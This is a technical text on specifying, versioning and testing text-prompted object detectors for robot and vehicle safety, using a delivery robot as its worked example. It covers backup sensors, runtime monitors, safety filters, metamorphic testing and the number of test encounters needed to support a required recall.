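| Inclusions | People sitting, lying, partly hidden or under a blanket; babies in strollers; construction workers | Labels on test images |
| Exclusions | People on posters or behind shop windows | Code that uses depth and a map |
| Extent of the box | The person and any wheelchair or scooter, including footrests | Labels on test images; code that combines boxes |
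| Example images | Typical and borderline cases for each inclusion and exclusion | Instructions for annotators |
| Distance | 3 m for a person lying down, 7 m for a wheelchair user, 9 m for a child on a scooter | Test plan |
| Recall | At least 99.9 percent of encounters in each group | Test plan |
| Threshold | A separate value for each prompt, starting at 0.15 for "person" | Detector settings |
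| Fallback | Treat any unnamed object over 10 cm high in the path as a person | Planner |
| Conditions | Daylight or lit streets, no snow | Limits on where and when the robot operates |

Only the first row consists of phrases, and they are not a translation of the definition. "Sleeping bag" is on the list because someone inside one may show no visible body parts, and the robot should leave the same space whether or not the bag is occupied. "Kick scooter" avoids confusion with a motor scooter. These wordings are candidates until the team compares them with alternatives on labelled images.

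The exclusions can't go into the prompts, since detectors handle negation poorly. Whether a figure is behind a shop window depends on its surroundings, and Salay and Czarnecki use the same example for a requirement that needs context. If the depth data doesn't show whether the figure is behind the window, the robot should assume it is a person on the pavement.

Example images show annotators where a category's boundaries lie. Chang and colleagues wrote a program that generates labelling instructions by searching a labelled dataset for representative pairs of images and text. Their evaluators preferred its output to the original nuImages instructions in 44 percent of comparisons. The program doesn't produce negative examples, so the robot's makers would have to choose pictures of posters and mannequins themselves.

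The distances follow from how far the robot and the person travel before the robot stops:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right) + m$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $t$ is the delay before it brakes, $a$ is its deceleration, $u$ is the person's speed towards it, and $m$ is the gap that should remain. With $v = 1.5$ m/s, $t = 0.8$ s, $a = 1.5$ m/s² and $m = 1$ m, the robot must detect a stationary person at 2.95 metres. A wheelchair approaching at 2 m/s raises this to 6.55 metres, and a child on a scooter at 3 m/s raises it to 8.35 metres. The table rounds these up. The prompt is "person" in all three cases, so it doesn't specify these different distances.

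The recall requirement depends on how much harm the makers will accept. Suppose they accept one collision per 100,000 encounters with a person lying in the path, and a separate proximity sensor stops the robot in 99 out of 100 cases when the detector fails. The detector may then miss one encounter in 1,000, which gives the 99.9 percent in the table. This holds only if the sensor is no more likely to fail when the detector fails. Demonstrating 99.9 percent recall would also take thousands of test encounters. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that existing proposals for showing that perception components are safe lacked this kind of argument, which connects the component's performance to the safety of the whole vehicle, and they provide a template for it.

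The requirement is stated per encounter because per-frame recall can be misleading. A detector with 90 percent recall per frame might miss each person briefly, or it might detect nine of ten people in every frame and never detect the tenth.

The team also has to decide which variations to test within each group. In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues use a sample list of pedestrian attributes that includes age, skin colour, clothing colour and hats, but not posture or mobility aids. This robot's makers would need to add those two. Four postures, five options for mobility aids, three light levels and three degrees of occlusion make 180 combinations, though some can't occur. Salay and Czarnecki recommend giving riskier cases more weight in the data, so people lying down should make up a larger share of the test images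 than of the people the robot meets.

An interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study asked whether 100 percent recall would be good enough if precision were only 50 percent. For this robot, the answer depends on what it does after a false detection. A short pause on a wide pavement is acceptable, but repeated stops in the middle of a crossing are not. If no threshold gives both enough recall and few enough false stops, the team needs a better detector or a narrower set of operating conditions.

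### Whether a frozen list is simply a closed-set detector

If the makers fix these five prompts, store their embeddings and remove the text encoder from the robot, they arguably have an ordinary closed-set detector. In an alignment-based model such as YOLOE, each stored embedding works like the weights for one class in a conventional network. Gannamaneni and colleagues similarly observe that averaging the embeddings of several prompts into one vector per class effectively makes CLIP a linear classifier. In a fusion-based model, the text still influences the image features, but with a fixed list the output again depends only on the image.

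Freezing the list prevents anyone from weakening the detector by typing a different word, and it lets the team test exactly what will run on the robot. But the meaning of each class still depends on its wording and on an encoder that another company may have trained on unpublished data. If that company releases a new encoder, the same word will produce a different vector. Because the old vectors are the same length as the new ones, they might load into the new model without an error, but the resulting scores would be meaningless.

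A detector with a frozen prompt list therefore runs as a closed-set detector, and the team can test it like one. But it lacks the labelled training examples, often imperfect, that help define each class in a conventional detector, so the team has to supply its own written definitions and labelled test images.

### Fixed lists, operator edits and lists written by a model

Some robots need a list that can change. An operator may want to search for a missing person's red jacket, and a language model may suggest an object that nobody expected. The more freely the list can change, the less of it the team can test in advance:

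| | Fixed list | Edited by an operator | Written by a language model at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team can test in advance | The exact list | Approved phrases and some combinations | The model's performance on sample scenes |
| New kinds of object | Wait for an update | Operator can add them | Model may name them |
| Main added risk | Every robot has the same omission | Untested wording, or a deleted hazard | The list may change between frames and omit a hazard |
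| Suitable use | Hazards | Search targets and additions for one site | Extra detections that can only add caution |

Operator-edited lists are hard to test exhaustively because a menu of 20 approved phrases allows more than a million different lists. In an alignment-based detector, each phrase's score is independent of the others, so the team can test the 20 phrases separately and then check how the system removes duplicate boxes. In a fusion-based detector, one phrase can change the results for another, as the forest search tests showed. It is safer to run the fixed hazard list in its own pass and the operator's phrases in a second one. This takes more computation, but it prevents anything the operator types from affecting how the robot detects people.

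Language models may be more useful before the robot is deployed. Mavridou and colleagues propose using a language model to list the possible readings of an ambiguous requirement. The software then shows engineers concrete scenarios in which the readings differ, and they accept or reject each one. If the requirement is "detect people on the pavement", a scenario might show someone who has just stepped off the kerb. The paper doesn't measure how well the method works, but the method leaves the decision to a person, who can record it in the specification.

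### Keeping the record and the robot in step

A specification is useful only if it describes the version of the system that is running. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 engineers and researchers. They describe developers retraining a model or changing a sensor without updating the documents, while testing falls behind the updates. They call the accumulated backlog "requirements debt". Prompts could make it worse because they are so easy to change.

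Suppose a developer changes "kick scooter" to "scooter" after the delivery robot misses a child. With the new phrase, the detector may find that child, but it may also detect parked motor scooters. The threshold and test results still come from the old phrase, so if the developer edits only the query list, the record will show a recall that nobody has measured for the current version.

To prevent this, the team can give the whole configuration one version number. The number should cover:

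- the exact prompts, including their order, articles and plurals
- the text encoder, the image model and any stored embeddings
- the thresholds and the settings for removing duplicate boxes
- the table that links each label to the robot's behaviour
- the definitions, the example images and the test results.

Any change to the prompt, even an added phrase that looks harmless, creates a new version and requires new tests of every hazard on the list, at least when the detector is fusion-based. An engineer quoted by Habibullah and colleagues warned that when something in a learned system is slightly off, the whole system may degrade completely.

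Before release, the team can also regenerate the embeddings from the recorded prompts and encoder and compare them with the ones stored on the robot. If the prompts are built into the network's weights, the team can export the model again and check that both copies give the same detections on a fixed set of images. The robot should log the version number with every incident, along with the active query list if an operator can edit it. Otherwise, investigators may not be able to tell whether the detector missed a wheelchair or its prompts did not include one.

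## What protects the system when a prompt fails

A version record helps investigators after an accident, but other parts of the robot have to prevent the accident when the detector misses someone. The better they do this, the less depends on the prompt. Let $m$ be the share of encounters in which the detector misses the hazard, $c$ the share of those misses in which another part of the robot still prevents harm, and $r$ the rate of harm that the makers accept. They then need

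$$m\,(1 - c) \le r$$

The delivery robot's detector was allowed to miss 1 encounter in 1,000 because the proximity sensor gave $c = 0.99$. If the hazard is a glass door that the sensor can't register, $c$ is 0 and the detector may miss only 1 encounter in 100,000, the accepted rate of harm. The miss rates reported for text-prompted detectors on research benchmarks are in whole percentages, far above that rate.

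Engineers have to measure $c$ on the cases that the detector missed, because fog or darkness can make the backup fail too. A second phrase in the same detector adds little protection, as the rewording tests showed.

### Sensing obstacles without naming them

Lidar and stereo cameras measure the distance to a surface whether or not anybody has a word for it. An occupancy grid collects these measurements. It divides the space around the robot into cells and stores for each cell the probability $p$ that something is in it, usually as

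$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because each new measurement then just adds or subtracts a number. A laser pulse that reflects from a cell raises $L$, and a pulse that passes through it to something farther away lowers $L$. Free-space estimation uses the same data to mark where the robot may go. A cautious design treats cells that no sensor has observed as occupied.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses an occupancy grid to keep a robot arm clear of everything around it. The paper compares this method in simulation with AEGIS, from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In AEGIS, a language model names the obstacle most likely to cause a collision, Grounding DINO draws a box around it, and the controller keeps the gripper away from it. Both methods were tested on an arm steered by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written task into movements. The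 table gives results over 1,600 episodes with everyday objects in the way.

| Protection | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| One named obstacle (AEGIS) | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Everything occupied | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct obstacle names, so naming errors don't explain its extra collisions. AEGIS protects only the gripper, and only against one object. The grid protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding, but the arm completed fewer tasks with it. In some failures, the model directed the arm toward an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

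In a test with a real robot arm, two lidars and two stereo cameras supplied the data for the grid. The arm avoided a person and a ball that repeatedly entered its workspace, without needing a name for either. It can't avoid an obstacle that no sensor has observed, or one that moves too fast for the map to be updated in time.

The grid can lose thin objects because most pulses miss them. Suppose a reflection adds 0.85 to $L$ and a pulse that passes through subtracts 0.4. If one pulse in four hits a wire, $L$ changes by $0.85 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.35$ with every four pulses, and the grid soon shows the cell as empty. Wilkinson and colleagues clear a cell only when all the neighbouring measurements reach beyond it, which should preserve more thin objects. Smaller cells also help, but they take longer to process. One update of the avoidance calculation took 6.5 milliseconds with 3-centimetre cells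 and 262 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells throughout. The researchers therefore used the smaller cells only around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds.

Clear glass lets most laser pulses through and gives stereo cameras little texture to match. Other hazards have no height. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, found that a map built from geometry alone let a robot drive over an expensive rug and an exercise mat, and through an area marked off with caution tape. A plastic bag causes the opposite error, because it fills cells just as a rock does. How much the prompt has to contribute therefore depends on the hazard:

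| Object | What geometry typically shows | What the prompt has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Mattress on a road | A solid obstacle | Little |
| Person lying on a pavement | A low obstacle | A reason to leave extra room |
| Cart in front of a walking robot | A surface that looks safe to stand on | The whole warning |
| Thin wire or glass door | Few occupied cells, or none | Most or all of the warning |
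| Spill or taped-off area | Free floor | The whole warning |
| Plastic bag | A solid obstacle | Proof that the robot may ignore it |

### Predicting that the detector has missed someone

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the detector and warns the planner when the detector's output may be wrong. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed a person. The monitor takes the internal features of YOLOv8, a closed-set detector, and an embedding of the whole image from DINO, a model that learned from images without captions. Two small networks turn these inputs into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor outputs the cosine similarity between the lists. The researchers trained the networks to give a high similarity for COCO images in which YOLOv8 had found every person and a low one for the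 rest. The planner accepts an image only if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The monitor's threshold was set so that it would wrongly reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people in all the test images and 84.5 percent of those in the images the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the gain was smaller, from 66.1 percent in all images to 71.4 percent in the accepted ones. The monitor doesn't find the people the detector missed, so its value depends on what the vehicle does when an image is rejected. If the vehicle slows down, it will also slow down for some images in which the detector missed nobody.

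Three standard methods for spotting unusual images barely helped on ordinary photographs, scoring 65.1 to 65.5 percent. A detector evidently misses many people in pictures that look normal.

The monitor has no text encoder, so a rare or ambiguous name can't mislead it. But it depends on the detector's features, and both learned from the same COCO photographs, so an unusual kind of pedestrian may be new to both. A team whose detector uses CLIP has no reason to use it for the monitor as well. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DINO with CLIP, recall in accepted images was slightly lower.

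The monitor was tested only with YOLOv8, and a text-prompted detector would add a problem. If changing "person" to "human" made an alignment-based detector miss people, the image features would stay the same, and so would the output of a monitor that used only those features. The team would have to retest the monitor with each new prompt and probably retrain it. The monitor also runs a second large network, and the team would have to measure the delay because the original tests did not.

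### Comparing a scene with a record of normal ones

Some failures involve familiar objects in the wrong place. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Tesla that braked for a stop sign on a billboard, and another that displayed the traffic lights on the back of a truck as working signals. The paper's monitor needs no examples of such cases. It stores embeddings from drives that the car handled safely, then compares each part of a new image with its closest stored match. If the two are too dissimilar, it marks that part as an anomaly. The embeddings come from DINOv2, a later version of DINO.

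In the best version of the monitor, OWLv2 proposes objects, a segmentation model outlines them, and the monitor averages the embeddings within each outline. On simulated drives, it flagged 44 percent of the frames with an anomaly and 17 percent of the normal ones, which is too many false alarms for a car to brake at every alarm. The monitor flagged only 17 percent of the frames with a stop sign on a billboard, perhaps because billboards also appear in normal scenes. On the same simulated drives, GPT-4o flagged 33 percent of the frames with an anomaly but only 3 percent of the normal ones.

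This version partly depends on a text-prompted detector, OWLv2. If the car's hazard detector is also OWLv2, both systems can miss an object that OWLv2 fails to propose. Another version avoids this problem by dividing the image into fixed squares. It caught 57 percent of the frames with an out-of-place object, such as a robot on the road, compared with 37 percent for the OWLv2 version, but it also raised false alarms on 33 percent of normal frames, compared with 18 percent. For a backup, independence may matter more than the OWLv2 version's better overall score if an alarm only makes the car slow down.

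### Screening whole images with a phrase

A third kind of monitor itself uses text. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to compare each dashcam frame with a phrase such as "a driving hazard on the road" and a contrasting phrase such as "normal driving scene". The monitor outputs the difference between the two scores and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. It draws no boxes, so it can respond to fog or smoke, which have no clear outline.

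One test used about 200 videos of unexpected hazards and a similar amount of normal driving. A monitor with seven specific categories, such as animals and construction zones, raised an alarm at some point in 96 percent of the hazard videos. It also did so in 66 percent of the normal ones, so some of its successes were probably luck. When an alarm required both a general phrase and a specific category, the figures fell to 92 percent of the hazard videos and 30 percent of the normal ones.

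On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the alarms and hazardous periods was 0.67 for low visibility, 0.23 for road debris and 0.04 for emergency scenes. Small debris may disappear when CLIP shrinks the image, and a single frame doesn't show whether a light is flashing. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same videos they used for evaluation, so results on new roads could be worse.

This monitor is the most likely of the three to fail together with a text-prompted detector, because it may share the detector's CLIP text encoder and is also sensitive to wording. Replacing "road work ahead" and its contrasting phrase with "construction zone" and a different contrasting phrase cut the combined score for that category from 0.564 to 0.305. The monitor can still add some protection because it evaluates the whole scene and needs no candidate box, but a team can't count that protection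 as independent.

Mao, Jhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested a related idea, letting users describe normal or abnormal conditions in their own words. On simulated images, half of them abnormal, the best version had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 83.6 out of 100. In rain it scored 67.1, about what a monitor would get by flagging every image as abnormal.

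### Turning a phrase into a region the robot avoids

A phrase can also restrict a robot's movement directly, as in "keep away from the laptop". The program that enforces the restriction is a safety filter. It checks every command before the robot executes it and changes the command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive where position $x$ is allowed and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. A simple version enforces

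$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance to the region in metres and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s from 50 centimetres away and at 0.2 m/s from 10 centimetres. At the edge it may not approach at all.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used such a filter for dangers that involve no collision, such as carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The system works as follows:

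1. It builds a 3D map of the objects on the table from 50 to 200 pictures with depth data.
2. CLIP compares each object with a fixed list of categories, and the object gets the closest name.
3. GPT-4o receives the name of the held object, the name of an object on the table and a relation such as "above", and answers whether the combination is unsafe.
4. For each unsafe combination, a program fits a smooth shape around the object. For "above", it extends the shape upwards beyond the arm's reach.
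5. The filter keeps the gripper outside the shape.

In one experiment, a person steered a robot arm carrying a cup of water around a laptop and some books, five times with each method. Without a filter, the arm violated at least one constraint in 59.4 percent of the time steps. A filter that prevented only collisions and other physical violations reduced this to 41.9 percent, and the full filter reduced it to zero.

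That zero includes only violations of regions the system itself had built. If CLIP had labeled the laptop a tray, GPT-4o might have found no danger, and the program would have built no region. The cup could have passed over the laptop without a recorded violation. In a separate test with more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o identified 99 percent of the correct ones when the researchers asked about each combination separately, but only 60 percent of the constraints it proposed were correct. When they asked for all the constraints at once, it identified 78 percent of the correct ones. Extra constraints mostly restrict the arm's movement, while a missing one leaves the laptop unprotected.

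Hu and colleagues state the same limit in the theorem behind AEGIS. It guarantees that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, but it assumes, among other things, "accurate safety assessment", which includes naming and locating the right obstacle. In their simulations, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, including obstacles that were misidentified, poorly located or modeled as too small. Some also involved parts of the arm that AEGIS did not protect.

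Wording also affects the size of the region. Santos and colleagues used OWLv2 to find what a person had told a wheeled robot to avoid, and projected its boxes onto the floor. For the same exercise area, "floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the correct size, and "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the correct size. The instruction also has to come early enough. In one simulation, recalculating the safe area took 3 seconds, and the robot could not avoid the mat if it was already too close when the instruction was given. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) adds a step in which a language model first turns free-form instructions into structured specifications, which a reviewer could in principle inspect.

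A more flexible design feeds the phrase into a trained network that judges each action without defining an explicit region. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested this in simulation in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. When a robot arm had to move a block past named obstacles, the filter reduced episodes with a collision from 76 to 46 percent, but task success fell from 100 to 40 percent. Giving the filter exact object positions instead of camera images did not reduce collisions further, so perception was not the only problem. In another test, collisions with the named obstacle rose from 26 to 52 percent when the objects were new to the filter. Such a network has no safety guarantee, even if it recognises everything correctly.

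There is less evidence for cars. Greer and colleagues gave a driving model written passenger instructions, such as to stop before a crosswalk, and compared its planned paths with recorded ones. The instructions greatly reduced a few extreme errors. Excluding those scenes, the average error was slightly higher with a typical instruction (2.93) than with none (2.88). The instructions were part of the model's input, and no filter enforced them.

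### Adding caution and removing it

A detection can make a robot more careful, as when "wire" makes it slow down, or less careful, as when "plastic bag" lets a car drive on. The second use needs much better evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that an object is dangerous, $C_h$ the cost of hitting a dangerous object and $C_s$ the cost of stopping for a harmless one. Stopping is the better choice when

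$$q > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_h}$$

If hitting the object is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.1 percent. A 1 percent chance that a wire is really there would then justify stopping. A car should drive over a supposed plastic bag only if it is at least 99.9 percent certain that the object is harmless. A detector score of 0.999 would not establish this, because scores are not reliable probabilities.

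Santos and colleagues' robot follows a rule that only adds caution. If $F_t$ is the forbidden area at time $t$ and $B_t$ is the area of the newly detected boxes, then

$$F_{t+1} = F_t \cup B_t$$

A wrong detection can make the robot take a longer route, but it can't open an area the map had closed. In the test with caution tape, the robot took 26.2 seconds to go around the taped area, compared with 17.6 seconds to drive through it. The rule has no step for deleting a false region, so enough false detections could trap the robot until a person intervened.

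Added caution can itself be dangerous in traffic. Greer and colleagues warn of rear-end collisions and of excessive yielding that blocks an intersection. If a needless stop is a tenth as harmful as hitting the object, the threshold for $q$ rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. On a motorway, a weak detection might therefore justify easing off the accelerator but not braking hard.

Robots sometimes need to relax collision avoidance, because an arm that avoids every object can't pick anything up. Wilkinson and colleagues clear the occupancy map inside the detector's boxes around objects the arm has to grasp or place things on. If the detector boxes the wrong object, the arm loses its protection against hitting it, and a hand inside the box could also disappear from the map. Brunke and colleagues let the arm carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water, so the permission depends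 on identifying what the arm is holding.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lets a person control the exception. A remote operator selects the switch that a humanoid robot should operate, and the filter stops protecting that switch while keeping the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the neighbouring one. The exception covers only that switch for one task, and no text prompt can create it. If the tool reaches the 5-centimetre limit and the operator's command still points towards the neighbouring switch, the arm withdraws and waits for new authorisation. A real robot operated the selected switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one.

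A car has no operator to confirm that each plastic bag is harmless. When the detector labels an object a plastic bag, the car's designers could have it still respond to the object, but differently, for example by slowing down and steering around it if the next lane is clear. Before letting the car drive over objects with that label, they would need tests with look-alike hazards and a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the same detector.

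## Testing a detector together with its prompts

The result of testing "plastic bag" against pale rocks applies to one configuration of the image model, the query list, the thresholds and the settings for removing duplicate boxes. A change to any of these calls for a new test. The delivery robot, for example, has five prompts and a threshold of 0.15 for "person", and it is allowed to miss at most one encounter in 1,000 with each group of people.

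### Why average precision is a poor acceptance measure

AP depends only on the order of the scores. If a new model version halves every score, the ranking and the AP stay the same, but a person who used to score 0.28 now scores 0.14 and falls below the robot's threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, make the related criticism that most research on detection in bad weather reports AP, which doesn't measure how many objects a car would miss, or how many false alarms it would raise, at the threshold it uses.

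AP also treats every image separately, but the danger for a vehicle is missing a person in several frames in a row, which is why the robot's specification is written in terms of encounters. Suppose the camera takes five usable frames before the robot has to brake, and the detector misses people in 10 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing someone in all five frames is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. If the misses depend on the person's clothing or posture, the detector may miss the same person every time, and the probability is then close to 1 in 10.

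The robot might pass an encounter if it detects the person in three consecutive frames before it gets within the specified distance, which is 3 metres for someone lying down. Greer and colleagues' hazard videos suit this kind of test because the annotations mark when each hazard became visible and when it began to endanger the car, for example when a dog on the pavement ran into the road. A detection between those two moments gives the car some warning.

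### Five kinds of test

The values in the last column are invented, apart from those in the robot's specification.

| Test | What the team varies | What it measures | A pass for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present objects | All approved wordings | Missed encounters in each group | The worst approved wording misses at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Absent objects | Ordinary empty scenes and look-alikes | False stops | At most one false stop in ten hours of ordinary driving |
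| Unnamed objects | Things that no prompt covers | Whether the rest of the system protects them | The planner leaves as much room as for a person |
| Changed list | Order, additions and removals | People lost or gained | No encounter fails because of the change |
| Degraded images | Darkness, blur, dirt and rain | Recall at each severity | Recall holds up to the limit of the operating conditions, and the robot stops beyond it |

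In the first test, each wording has to pass by itself. The robot's fixed list has one wording per hazard, but an operator's menu may have several, and a good wording could raise the average enough to hide a bad one. LexiDet-OVD therefore reports the worst prompt's score as well as the mean.

Tests on images that don't contain the prompted object need two separate sets. Recordings of ordinary pavements show how often the robot will stop for nothing. Hard negatives, such as mannequins for "person" or parked motor scooters for "kick scooter", show which mistakes the detector can make. Because the team chose the hard negatives for their difficulty, the error rate on them doesn't predict the rate on the street, and a rate pooled from both sets would mean very little. If a prompt names a safeguard, the hard negatives should include machines with that part removed, as in MissingBench-Verified.

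The test with objects that aren't on the prompt list covers the depth sensors, the planner and any catch-all prompt, because the detector can't name these objects correctly. It should also record how often the detector gives an object a listed name that makes the robot less careful. Someone outside the team should choose the objects after the team has frozen the list, so that the test isn't limited to the kinds of things the team had already thought of.

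Changing the prompt list should not affect the scores of an alignment-based detector such as OWLv2, so a difference probably means a software fault. Some change is normal in a fusion-based detector, and the team has to compare the detections of each person across lists, as Kim and colleagues did in the forest. The team can use the result to judge how risky the next edit to a fixed list would be or, if the robot's operator can edit the list, to help decide whether the system is acceptable at all.

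### Degraded images and coverage

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, give a workable way to run the last kind of test. They added motion blur, darkness or a masked-out rectangle, each at three severities, to street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and kept the prompts the same. Their main safety measure, the critical omission rate, is the share of images in which a model's output leaves out at least one safety-critical class that is present.

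An average can hide a large drop in one class. When the rectangle covered about 8 percent of the image, the average overlap score of one conventional segmentation model fell from 77 to 66 percent, but its score for one of the 19 classes fell from 79 to 17 percent. The results for vision-language models are harder to interpret, because some models did badly even on clean images. CLIP had an omission rate of 94 percent both on clean images and in severe darkness, so the test could show almost no harm from the darkness. Qwen2-VL's omission rate rose from 72 percent on clean images to 86 percent with severe blur. These are older models, and they listed or described objects without drawing boxes. A team should first check that its detector does well on clean images, and then report both the recall at each severity and the drop.

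The severities should also be based on the conditions the robot will meet. Cheng and Li masked up to 25 percent of the image, while *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) masks up to 60 percent and also adds fog and image compression. Neither limit is right for every robot. The delivery robot's makers could measure how dark its streets get and how dirty its lens becomes between cleanings, then test somewhat beyond both levels.

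Mavridou and colleagues propose a set of tools called SemaLens to check whether the test images cover all these conditions. One tool uses a model like CLIP to compare each unlabelled image with phrases such as "pedestrian at night", and counts a phrase as covered if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Another would generate images for missing conditions. The proposal has no measured results yet. It could save a lot of labelling, but if CLIP represents a name poorly, the tool may count the wrong images as covering it. People would have to check a sample, particularly when the detector's text encoder also comes from CLIP.

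### Metamorphic testing

Counting misses requires labels, and labelling every frame of a long recording is expensive. Metamorphic testing can avoid most of that labelling. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) presents it as a response to the "oracle problem", which is that testers often have no correct answer to compare an output with. They can instead check the outputs for two related inputs against a metamorphic relation, a rule for whether and how the output should change when the input changes in a given way.

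For two prompts $p$ and $p'$ with the same meaning, the relation is

$$D_\tau(I, p) \approx D_\tau(I, p')$$

where $D_\tau(I, p)$ is the set of boxes that score above the threshold $\tau$. The sign $\approx$ means that the boxes pair up one to one and that each pair overlaps closely, for example with an IoU of at least 0.8. If they don't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The delivery robot's makers could use relations such as these:

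- If they replace "stroller" with "baby carriage", the boxes stay the same.
- If they reverse the query list, the boxes stay the same.
- If they flip the image from left to right, the boxes flip with it.
- If they add "hat" to the list, every earlier "person" box remains.

A detector that ignored its prompts could pass all four, so the team also needs relations that require the output to change. *PARC* (2025), a framework for testing vision-language models, makes this distinction between "reformulations", which keep the correct answer, and "semantic changes" such as negation, which alter it. For a detector, "person wearing a helmet" and "person without a helmet" should never return the same box.

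These checks need no labels, so the team can run them on every recording it has. Testers have applied the method to driving software, and *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) extends it to robots that act on language instructions.

Agreement between two outputs is weak evidence that either is right, because equivalent prompts often miss the same objects. Leaving out the objects that both prompts missed gives a more informative measure. For YOLO-World-v2 on LVIS, Thakur and Singhal found that two equivalent prompts had the same outcome for 89.9 percent of all objects, but among objects that at least one prompt found, both found only 73.9 percent. A metamorphic test can show that a detector is faulty, but the team still needs labelled encounters to show that the detector finds enough people.

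### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the robot completes $n$ independent encounters without a miss. If its true miss rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the largest $p$ for which this probability is still at least 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the team therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The specification sets this rate separately for people lying down, wheelchair users and children on scooters, so the team needs about 9,000 encounters in total. A rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters per group. The limit for a hazard that no other sensor can detect, such as the glass door in the previous section, was 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 encounters. Adding a sensor that detects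 glass is then more sensible than continuing to test the prompt.

A single miss raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the team would need about 4,700 encounters to support 1 in 1,000. The team has to decide before the test how many encounters to run and how many misses to allow. If it keeps adding encounters after each miss until the bound is low enough, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

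The detector also needs a miss rate well below the required one to have a good chance of passing. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance.

All of this assumes independent encounters, and it is easy to count too many. Thirty frames of the same person in the same light are nearly one observation. A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

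$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of frames per encounter and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within an encounter. If 100 encounters have 30 frames each and $\rho$ is 0.8, the 3,000 frames are worth about 124 independent ones. Rewordings don't add encounters either. Six phrases tried on 500 people give 3,000 results, but there are still only 500 people, and a clean result supports a bound of about 1 in 170.

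Encounters can also reveal less when they share a street, a camera or a wheelchair. Three thousand passes by the same volunteer in one car park would show little about how well the detector finds other wheelchair users. Most encounters with people lying down will have to be staged, so the team should vary the people, clothing, places and light as much as it can. It could search for failures in simulation, but it would need real encounters to check that simulated misses resemble real ones.

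### A qualification study with driving images

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, September 2026) shows what a repeatable test before deployment can look like. The study tested LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5-preview on 1,000 daytime front-camera images from the nuScenes dataset, all recorded in Boston. The models answered in text and did not draw bounding boxes. All three date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

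The prompt contained a fixed list of objects (car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian, and traffic lights by colour) and eight rules. For example, the models had to name each object as many times as it appeared and leave out pedestrians on the pavement. Because earlier research had found errors in driving-dataset labels, two people relabelled the images under the same rules. A program then compared each answer with their labels, using WordNet to recognise synonyms.

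| Model | Lists with no error | Objects invented | Objects overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they falsely reported, and missing an object is the worse error for a car. The study adds both kinds of error into one total, which is lowest for GPT-4.5-preview. That model missed 532 fewer objects than GPT-4o but falsely reported 98 more, so a team that cared mostly about avoiding needless braking could reasonably prefer GPT-4o. A safety test should count the two kinds of error separately and weight each by the harm it causes.

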